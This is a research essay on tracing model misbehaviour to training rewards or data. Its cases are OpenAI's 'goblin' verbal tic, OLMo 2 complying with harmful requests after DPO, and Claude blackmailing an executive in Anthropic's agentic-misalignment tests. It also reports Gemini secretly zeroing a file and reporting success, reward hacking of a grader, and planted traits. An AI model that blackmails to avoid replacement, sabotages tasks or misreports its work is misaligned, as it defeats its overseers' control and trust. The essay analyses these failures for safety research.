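OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit its models had of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors. The habit seems to have arisen because a reward altered what a model wrote and some of that writing became training data for later models. In the sycophancy experiments, the influence ran in the other direction, with preference data helping to determine what training rewarded.

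The habit was harmless and involved no sabotage. Nothing suggests that the models had an aim or deliberately gave anyone worse work. The case is still useful because OpenAI followed the habit across several models and examined both the reward and the data, which few investigations of a deployed model have done.

### How OpenAI found the reward

The first clear sign of the goblin habit came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was too familiar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include the word in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. These figures couldn't identify a cause, because a new release changes many things at once.

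The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a trigger. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" added a system prompt asking for a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Users chose the personality themselves, and those who pick "Nerdy" may also talk more about fantasy games, but this could hardly explain the whole gap. If we treat 78 as a risk ratio, the E-value is about 155.

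The prompt is a better rival explanation, since a request for playful language could produce goblins without any special reward. But OpenAI figures reported in PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* are evidence against it. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Nerdy's rate therefore grew about 40-fold and the default rate 1.6-fold. If the default is typical of all other responses, Nerdy responses in GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as the rest. Unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt between the two releases, most of the gap in GPT-5.4 must have come from training.

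OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were. At least 21 datasets are needed to get 76.2%. If there were 21 independent datasets and each was equally likely to show higher scores for either kind of answer, the answers with creature words would come out ahead at least this often only about 1% of the time.

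The audit doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Playful answers may have scored well and also happened to mention goblins more often. As with sycophancy, optimisation could make the habit more common in either case.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI tracked creature words during training with and without that prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. This is roughly what would happen if training added the same amount to the logit of "goblin" everywhere, so that rates of, say, 1% and 0.01% both tripled. In the released models, however, the default personality's rate rose far less than Nerdy's. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps later training suppressed the words in ordinary answers, or the samples from training covered different tasks.

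OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It then identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Generated data as a mediator

OpenAI described a feedback loop. A reward for playful style favours some answers with creature words, so the model writes more of them. Those answers enter the fine-tuning data, and training on them strengthens the habit. The reward can therefore reach a later model by two routes:

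- directly: reward → later model's weights → creature words
- through data: reward → earlier model's weights → generated text → later model's training data → later model's weights → creature words

The generated text is a mediator of the reward and, if it strengthens the later model's habit, also a training-data cause.

An auditor who looked only at the data would have found many examples with goblins, called the habit a data artifact and cleaned up the examples. With the reward still in place, the next model could have learned the habit again and written new examples for its successor to train on. If the auditor had instead removed the reward but kept the old data, the habit might have barely changed, and the reward would have seemed not to be the cause even though it had produced the data.

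### Separable effects

To divide the reward's effect between the routes, we need to know how often a model would mention goblins if it trained with the reward, but on the data that would have existed without it. In 2010, Robins and Richardson proposed defining such mixed outcomes by splitting a cause into components that an experimenter can set independently. The resulting quantities are called separable effects.

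Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain the idea with nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in cigarettes cause them only in other ways. Smokers get both components and non-smokers get neither, so ordinary data never show one without the other. A nicotine-free cigarette would separate them. If N is 1 for people exposed to nicotine and O is 1 for people exposed to the other substances, the separable direct effect is

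E[Y(n=0, o=1)] − E[Y(n=0, o=0)]

Under these assumptions, this effect equals the natural direct effect, because smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes would have the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. But it describes an intervention researchers could carry out on people. They could also check the assumptions in a trial with all four combinations of N and O, for example by testing whether the other substances affect blood pressure.

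In the earlier example where a hidden 10% of runs distorted the natural effects, a trial that set suitable components of the trigger would measure the mixed average directly.

In the goblin case, one component is using the reward to train the model that writes the data, and the other is using it to train the later model. Developers would normally use the reward for both models or neither, but they could use it for only one.

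The data route would then include every change that the reward made to the generated text. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* describes a related problem, where separable effects no longer reflect mediation through the mediator alone because the treatment also changes something else that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Here, the reward probably made the generated text more playful overall, and playful text might make a later model mention goblins more often even if the text mentioned none.

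### Four training runs

A simple experiment would train the later model four times, with the reward kept or removed and the generated data left alone or filtered for creature words. The table gives invented results, in goblin mentions per 10,000 responses, for three possible explanations.

| Training run | Only the data matters | Only the direct route matters | Both matter and interact |
|---|---|---|---|
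| Reward kept, data unfiltered | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Reward kept, data filtered | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| Reward removed, data unfiltered | 40 | 10 | 22 |
| Reward removed, data filtered | 10 | 10 | 10 |

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time. Making both changes at once only allows a comparison of the first run with the last, and all three explanations predict the same fall from 40 to 10 between those runs. Even a complete success could not show how much each change contributed. OpenAI also did not report a goblin rate for a model trained after the repair.

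In the last column, the reward adds 6 mentions when the data is filtered and 18 when it isn't. The unfiltered data adds 12 mentions without the reward and 24 with it. The total of 30 is therefore made up of 6 from the direct route alone, 12 from the data alone and 12 from their interaction.

Sampling enough answers would be easy, since detecting an interaction of this size with 80% power would take roughly 48,000 responses from each model. Training would cost more, especially because two runs with identical settings can differ by chance, so each combination would need several runs. Smaller models could make this affordable, though habits might not spread in the same way in them.

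Filtering is also an imperfect way to block the data route. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for owls, through data consisting only of number sequences. Gisler, He and Qiu found a similar effect in ordinary prose in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. After filtering out animal words and unfaithful paraphrases, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest. That copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. The difference was 18 points even when the original sentences insulted dolphins. They tested five animals, and the effect was large only for dolphins and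 eagles.

A word filter might therefore miss part of the data route, but it's unclear whether this applies to OpenAI's own training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the number-sequence effect appeared in open models with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also usually weakened or vanished if the system prompt changed between training and testing. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

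A better experiment would replace the generated data instead of filtering it. The developer would train two versions of the earlier model, with and without the reward, and have both answer the same prompts. The later model would then train on one of the two sets of answers. This would set the two components of the reward separately and remove any hidden traces of the reward from the data.

### Evidence for each route

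Experiments on smaller models show that a habit can spread even when no text generated by one model is used to train the next. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, under a single system prompt, on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. The trained model cheated in 50% of answers under that prompt and in 42% to 55% under three others, including one that forbade cheating.

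Their goblin experiments gave more varied results. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then tested the models under the others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60% of answers with that prompt and 51% with other prompts. After training under a prompt called "Playful Mentor", the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher with that prompt than with the others. Habits generally spread less when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its usual one.

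If this result carries over to Nerdy, which also called for a playful mentor, little of Nerdy's effect should have spread directly. But reinforcement learning may spread habits differently from fine-tuning on examples, and earlier training matters too. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, sycophancy it later learned under other prompts spread more widely. The gap between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. Goblins in ordinary fine-tuning data might likewise have helped the Nerdy reward influence other personalities. If so, the interaction between the two routes could be large.

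### What GPT-5.5 adds

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 dropped. This removed the trigger for the mentions but left the model's tendency to produce them in place. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else did, mentions would have fallen by about 66% with no change to the model's weights.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The mentions now occurred without the personality that first triggered them. This fits the data route well, because OpenAI found creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

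The reward could also have acted directly on GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI found the cause, when the reward may still have been in use. If OpenAI built GPT-5.5 from an earlier model's weights, the model could have inherited the habit from them. It could also have learned the habit from pretraining text, if that text included web pages that quoted ChatGPT. A filter on fine-tuning examples would miss those pages. OpenAI's account doesn't confirm or rule out any of these possibilities.

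Some possible explanations don't involve the Nerdy reward. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities, but a model could learn goblin metaphors from the internet and use them mainly when asked to be playful. Rewards for other personalities, such as Quirky, might also have favoured creatures. The audit and the parallel rise during training make the Nerdy reward the most likely main cause, but without a training run that omitted it, we can't tell how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

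Outside observers had tried to explain the habit before OpenAI published its findings. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* reports a test of five GPT-5 models with short prompts, such as a request for a creature beginning with "G", to which GPT-5.5 always answered "giraffe". It takes the results as evidence against a cause in reinforcement learning from human feedback and leans towards a habit of coding personas as the explanation. But a tendency to slip goblins into metaphors need not affect one-word answers. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten attempts at an open-ended question about fantasy, but a model that mentioned them in 1% of its answers would produce the same result 90% of the time.

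OpenAI added an instruction in Codex for GPT-5.5 not to mention the creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction's list of creatures, which includes raccoons and pigeons. Like retiring the personality, the instruction could hide the habit without changing what the model had learned. The number of goblin mentions in Codex is therefore a poor measure of whether a repair to training has worked.

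### A habit that was easy to find

*The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the episode, argues that people noticed the habit only because it involved a single noun, which anyone can search for. Changes in how a model frames an ambiguous question or how often it uses its tools would be much harder to spot. The commentary also infers that the effects of rewards probably spread to other contexts far more often than known cases suggest. That is plausible, but one conspicuous example isn't enough to estimate how often it happens.

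Insecure code would be one of the harder cases. Suppose a reward made a model slightly more careless when it wrote programs for a disfavoured client, and the developer used those programs to train the next model. Searching for a suspicious word would find nothing, and auditors who looked more thoroughly might find insecure code near the client's name and conclude that the failure was a data artifact, although the insecure code existed only because of the reward. To avoid this mistake, the developer would need to record which model wrote each example and which rewards had shaped that model.

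## Harmful answers in OLMo 2: removing and relabelling training data

A training-data ablation retrains a model with some examples removed or altered and compares the resulting models. This requires the original data, the starting checkpoint and the training recipe, all of which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published for OLMo 2. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used them to trace a failure that nobody had deliberately introduced.

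### A word limit that undoes a refusal

After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, whether or not the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". After the next stage, DPO, it still refused in all 100 attempts without the word limit, but complied 95% of the time with it.

Xiao and Aranguri found the same pattern in 120 harmful requests that came from a public collection of chatbot conversations and included an instruction about length, tone or format. They sampled 100 answers per request and had GPT-5-mini grade them. Harmful answers became much more common from the first checkpoint to the second, but only when the request included such an instruction. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

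The comparison traces the failure to the DPO stage but doesn't separate the stage's data from its objective. The data consisted of 378,000 pairs of answers. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The best became the preferred answer, and a random one of the others became the rejected answer. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the DPO loss is

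loss = −log σ(h), where h = β × [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]

As in the section on sycophancy, π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training and β is the penalty weight. The value of h starts at zero, and training raises it by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

### From a direction to a ranking

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri looked for pairs that differed in the same way as the model's answers before and after DPO:

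1. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions. They kept the 150 requests that produced a harmful answer only from the DPO checkpoint and only with the instructions.
2. They fed both checkpoints' answers through the earlier checkpoint and averaged its internal state at layer 20 over each answer. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's average from the DPO checkpoint's, then averaging over the 150 requests, gave a direction, v.
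3. For each training pair, they subtracted the average state for the rejected answer from that for the preferred answer. The pair's score was the cosine similarity between this difference and v, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways.
4. They removed the highest-scoring pairs or swapped their labels, then repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint.

Adding v to the earlier checkpoint's internal state made it comply with harmful requests, again mainly those with a formatting instruction. This suggests that v is involved in the mechanism that produces the compliance. The retraining in the last step tests where the compliance originated.

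In the five highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude, explicit or insulting request and the rejected answer refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the refusal was preferred, so the data rewarded both compliance and refusal. Compliance may sometimes have been preferred because GPT-4o gave credit for following detailed instructions.

### The effect of retraining

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful answers | Other abilities |
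|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | No noticeable loss in mathematics or instruction-following |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four selected models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

The first two changes also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

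Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe ranking, which is based on v, with two others. One used GPT-5-mini to judge how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. The other used LESS, a gradient-based method. Removing 30,000 pairs worked best with the probe ranking, but the other two did better for the smallest removals.

Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. Sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests from two checkpoints, with and without added instructions, produces 3.2 million answers. Grading them would cost about $2,100 at the judge's average price per answer. A developer who reused the procedure with far fewer requests could avoid most of this expense.

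### Predicting the result without retraining

Data attribution methods estimate how much individual examples contributed to a behaviour. The classic approach is the influence function, which estimates how the behaviour would change if training gave one example slightly more weight:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here φ measures the behaviour, ℓ is the loss on the example, and the gradients ∇ are the rates at which φ and ℓ change with the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it for a large model.

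Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced φ with the strength of a chosen direction v inside the network. This measures influence on a concept, such as malice, instead of on the wording of one answer. They then simplified the formula by ignoring H and the way that changes in weights alter internal states. This left

score = vᵀ[a(y) − a(y′)]

where a(y) is the internal state for the training answer and a(y′) is the state for the model's own answer. Xiao and Aranguri's score has almost the same form, with the rejected answer in place of the model's own. Their method can therefore be seen as a rough approximation to an influence function.

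Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 seconds with the simplified score, and 57 seconds with a still simpler version that dropped a(y′). The simple scores worked well when the harmful training examples resembled the test questions, but were unreliable when the training examples contained mathematical mistakes and the test was for malice.

Researchers often test such methods on planted data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed harmful examples into fine-tuning data for Llama 2. Only 0.1% of the examples in the standard influence function's top ten were harmful, compared with 99.6% for a method based on internal states and their gradients. But finding harmful examples is different from finding influential ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture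 of good and bad advice. A safety classifier distinguished the two almost perfectly, much better than influence scores did. Even so, choosing examples by influence changed the trained model's behaviour at least as much as choosing them with the classifier.

### What retraining estimates

Let Y(D, O) be the failure rate after training on data D with objective O, from a fixed checkpoint. Removing a group of examples S estimates

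E[Y(D, O)] − E[Y(D without S, O)]

where E averages over random features of training, such as the order of the examples. This is the effect of those examples with the objective held fixed and the rest of the data present. A positive result establishes a training-data cause. It doesn't rule out a training-objective cause, because the same pairs might do less harm under another objective, as happened with sycophancy in OLMo 3.

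This is not a natural indirect effect, which requires a cause that precedes the examples. Suppose the cause is GPT-4o's way of grading, and the alternative is a grader that considers safety first. If the labels are the mediator, the total natural indirect effect is the change in the failure rate from training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the other grader's, with everything else unchanged. To estimate it, researchers would relabel the whole dataset with the second grader and retrain. That grader would probably swap some of the 30,000 pairs, leave others alone and change some pairs outside the group, so removing or swapping the entire group produces a dataset that neither grader would have created.

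An ablation also doesn't measure how much of the word limit's effect passes through v in the finished model, which is measured with patching instead.

### Why removing and swapping answer different questions

Under the DPO loss, each training step on a pair moves the weights in the direction that increases h, with strength σ(−h). Removing the pair eliminates this update. Swapping its labels replaces it with an update of strength σ(h) in the opposite direction, so the total change is σ(−h) + σ(h) = 1.

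At the start of training, when h is zero, removal changes the push by 0.5 and swapping by 1. If the model has learned the preference and h is 2, removal changes the push by only 0.12, while swapping still changes it by 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that, for a simple class of models, swapping a label shifts the gradient by the same vector regardless of the current weights, but in neural networks the vector depends on the weights.

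Removal therefore tests whether the failure would have occurred without these examples. Swapping tests what would have happened if the grader had chosen the other answer in every pair, so it removes the original preference and also trains the model on the opposite one. This added training can have a large effect. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels of OLMo 3's Qwen3 pairs, sycophancy fell to 0.6%, whereas removing every pair would have left it at its original 12%.

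Xiao and Aranguri took the success of swapping as a sign that the OLMo 2 data contained systematically mislabelled pairs. But swapping could have worked even if the original labels were correct, because teaching a model to prefer refusals should make it refuse more often. The content of the pairs is better evidence of mislabelling, though some labels are debatable. One of the top five pairs involved a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many people would consider acceptable.

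Removing and relabelling training data also have different effects in simpler classifiers. *Datamodels* (2022) reports that for half of the test images in a standard collection, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to change the prediction. Mislabelling can work even when removing any small group of images would leave the prediction correct. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) also found that changing a prediction took fewer relabelled examples than removed ones.

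### When other examples teach the same lesson

Groups of examples, like network components, can replace each other, and removing one group then has no effect.

Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate, and training on a random 5% alone produced a slightly higher rate than the full dataset. Most of the examples were therefore unnecessary for producing the misalignment.

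The choice of examples still mattered. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. But training on the least influential examples alone also produced a misaligned model. The researchers note that influence scores for individual examples don't reveal interactions between kinds of examples. Such interactions could matter a lot, because even clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data.

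Some habits may not come from any obvious group of training examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove habits that OLMo picked up in supervised fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the documents, chosen by any of several attribution methods, hardly affected the habit. For most of the habits studied, no method did better than removing documents at random. Refusal was the main exception, which may help explain why filtering worked so well in OLMo 2.

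Earlier training stages can also supply substitutes for removed examples. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the public data for OLMo 3. They removed DPO examples that taught the model to write a questionable kind of fan fiction, but DPO still tended to strengthen the behaviour. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, and removing the DPO examples could not undo what the model had already learned from that cluster.

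### Variation between runs and the choice of groups

Training on the same data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore treats the effect of data as a change in the distribution of outcomes over many training runs. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that attribution methods usually predict the average behaviour of newly trained models, not how one particular model would have differed if its data had changed. Removing data from OLMo 2's training set thus shows what the data tends to produce, which is slightly different from showing why Ai2's released checkpoint behaves as it does.

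*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) models the result of a single retraining as the expected result plus noise. The noise can be large. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted response to a nonsense word in a small Qwen model. After three runs with identical settings, the response appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests. In a closely related experiment, removing the answers that had earned a bonus lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The answers that had earned a bonus clearly mattered, but a single pair of runs would have given a poor estimate of their effect.

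If failure rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point reduction with 80% power would take about 16 runs with the examples and 16 without them. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtering experiment, but few researchers could afford this for a full DPO stage. The OLMo 2 results are stronger evidence that both changes helped than that one helped more than the other (a 78% reduction versus 63%).

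Choosing a group after seeing several results can also exaggerate its effect. Xiao and Aranguri used four rankings to decide which source models to exclude, and each gave a different set of four. The most effective set came from one variant of the probe. If the 84% reduction from excluding that set was the best of the four results, a fresh training run and new test prompts would probably show a smaller reduction. Excluding four models also removes a lot of data. If all 20 models had supplied equal numbers of answers, about 37% of pairs, or roughly 139,000, would include at least one of the four. A fair comparison would remove a similar number of pairs involving four random models.

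Even a group of training pairs chosen in advance may share several features. The highest-scoring OLMo 2 pairs involved compliance with harmful requests, but many also involved comedy, sexual content and detailed formatting instructions. Removing these pairs therefore gives an estimate of the combined effect of all these features. Researchers could isolate the effect of compliance by separately removing similar comic or explicit pairs in which both answers complied, then comparing the results.

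### Changing the objective instead

Researchers can also keep the preference data fixed and change the training objective. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, added a penalty when a model's preference between two answers depended on an internal representation of sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whereas methods that changed only the data had failed.

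Such a success does not show that the objective caused the problem, and the same is true of the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed. Bhalla and colleagues demonstrated this by planting the goblin habit in a model's training data. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts to mention goblins, and added DPO pairs that favoured such answers for another 5%. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of tests. Subtracting a score for goblin content from the reward greatly reduced the habit, even though the researchers had created it by changing the data.

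The reverse experiment requires access to the training data, which most developers don't release. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire could change one component of OLMo's training and compare the result with the official checkpoints. Outsiders can't do this for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, because DeepSeek has not released the training data. They could fine-tune R1 on new examples of good or bad code for Tibetan clients, but this would show how those examples can affect the finished model, not which original examples caused the failure.

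## Claude's blackmail: bad rewards or pretraining text

Anthropic can retrain its own models with different data or rewards, and it used this ability to investigate why Claude had blackmailed people in tests.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025, describes the original experiment. A model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company, and its system prompt tells it to serve American interests. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and that he will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that has different goals. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at the same rate, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79% of runs.

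Two things triggered the blackmail: the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. When the researchers removed both, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. With the threat alone, Opus 4's blackmail rate was still 86%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 80% to about zero. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make blackmail more likely and had closed off honest ways for Alex to protect its goals, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, where Anthropic knew of no such case.

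Models often wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so they don't seem to have misunderstood what they were doing. Their stated wish to survive is less reliable evidence of why they did it, since Macar and colleagues found that removing it from the reasoning hardly changed the outcome.

### Three possible origins

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

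1. Anthropic's safety training accidentally encouraged this behaviour.
2. Other training, such as the tasks that make Claude more capable, generalised badly.
3. Safety training did not cover situations like this one, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

An accidental reward for blackmail would be a training-objective cause. The second explanation could involve either the objective or the data. The third combines pretraining text, which is a training-data cause, with a lack of examples that would have counteracted it. As with sycophancy, there may be no unique way to divide responsibility between the two.

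Kutasov and colleagues believe the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. They suggest that Claude therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) called this plausible but less certain to be the complete explanation.

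The claim that safety training left a gap and the claim that stories about bad AIs filled it need separate evidence. The 2025 results suggest that the stories can't be the whole explanation. The 16 models presumably learned from much of the same internet text, yet their blackmail rates ranged from zero to 96%. Among Anthropic's models, the threat of replacement alone led to blackmail in 1% of runs with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 86% with Opus 4. Differences in safety training could account for this variation, but so could differences in rewards or abilities.

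### What the remedies show

Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of additional training. The first four rows of the table give Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour on three tests, which offered opportunities for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers only blackmail, and the additional training for that row started from a base model, which has only been pretrained.

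| Additional training | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values and reasons | 22% | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this second kind of material | 22% | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 22% | 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories about good AIs | 65% | 19% |

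The plain refusals had surprisingly little effect, given how closely they resembled the tests. The advice was much less similar to the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only commented on it, but it worked far better. It took 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 85 million for the larger set of reasoned refusals. Much of its effect came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

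The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. In a smaller experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of such stories and then fine-tuned it on general chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often than a model with the same fine-tuning but no stories.

These experiments show that better training data reduces misbehaviour, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Let T be the pretraining text about AI, R the rewards and A the additional training. The experiments with remedies measure

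E[Y(T, R, with A)] − E[Y(T, R, without A)]

whereas the effect of stories about bad AIs is

E[Y(T, R, without A)] − E[Y(T without those stories, R, without A)]

The first difference can be large even if the second is zero, as with the goblin habit that Bhalla and colleagues planted.

The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* offers two alternative explanations. (Hyperstition here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about.) Claude might have imitated human blackmailers in its training text, such as resentful employees, because the scenario contained so many clues pointing towards blackmail. Reinforcement learning might instead have given it a weak drive to seek power. In either case, many stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the tendency.

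One reply to the essay argued that the experiments are useful but inconclusive evidence, because they show that what a model learns before fine-tuning can still affect it afterwards. That seems right, since it would be harder to believe that the original stories had an effect if the added ones had made no difference. But the added stories were concentrated in a short period of training, and a model instructed to follow Claude's constitution wrote them. Science fiction scattered across a huge collection of web pages might have a much weaker influence.

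A fix can also stop one behavior without removing its cause. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anyone in the original test, but Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled it. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of an experiment that the models had supposedly already objected to. Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20. In one of these runs, it reasoned that the team would notice a cancelled job and restart it, so it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported success. This comes close to value-driven sabotage, because Gemini objected to the goal and knowingly delivered something other than what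 the team had asked for. These failures may have different causes from the blackmail.

### The fall during reinforcement learning

If a reward had taught Claude to blackmail, further training with that reward should have made blackmail more common or at least sustained it. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and gave all four further reinforcement learning. Misbehaviour declined even in the version without the documents, and the versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. They concluded that neither the safety training nor the other training caused the problem.

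This is stronger evidence against a bad reward than a successful remedy would be, because the experiment applied a set of rewards and measured the result. However, the run included only tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it provides very little evidence about the second explanation. If rewards for finishing coding tasks had taught Claude to reach its goals by any available means, we could not learn that from a run without those tasks.

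The result counts against bad rewards as the explanation only to the extent that the new run's rewards resembled those used for Claude 4. If Anthropic had already corrected a faulty reward, blackmail could have fallen in the new run even if the old reward had caused it. The new run also used a much smaller model than Opus 4, and small models may respond differently to the same rewards.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, says that misbehaviour fell only slightly in a scaled-down run and levelled off early. One would expect this if safety training did no harm but the model soon had nothing more to learn from it about situations it didn't cover. Another experiment more directly supports the idea of a gap in the training's coverage. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat-based training tasks, while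 leaving the users' messages unchanged. Misbehaviour in the tests then fell somewhat faster, although the tools were never useful for the training tasks.

A developer could test the second explanation by repeating the run with coding and other agent tasks included and comparing it with a run that left them out. Measuring the blackmail rate at successive checkpoints of the original Claude 4 training would be even more direct, and could trace any sharp rise to a particular stage.

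### Changing the AI's name

In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues changed the name that the scenario gave the AI. The model misbehaved quite often as Claude, and significantly more often under randomly chosen names. The researchers think a different name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training shaped. This could have contributed to Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate, since Opus 4 was playing an AI named Alex in that scenario.

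We can treat this as a test of whether the model's persona is a mediator. Let X be 1 when the AI has another name and 0 when it is called Claude. The mediator M is the extent to which the model responds as the Claude character, and Y is 1 when it commits sabotage. Like any prompt counterfactual, the experiment measures the total effect of X on Y, which may include effects that don't go through the persona.

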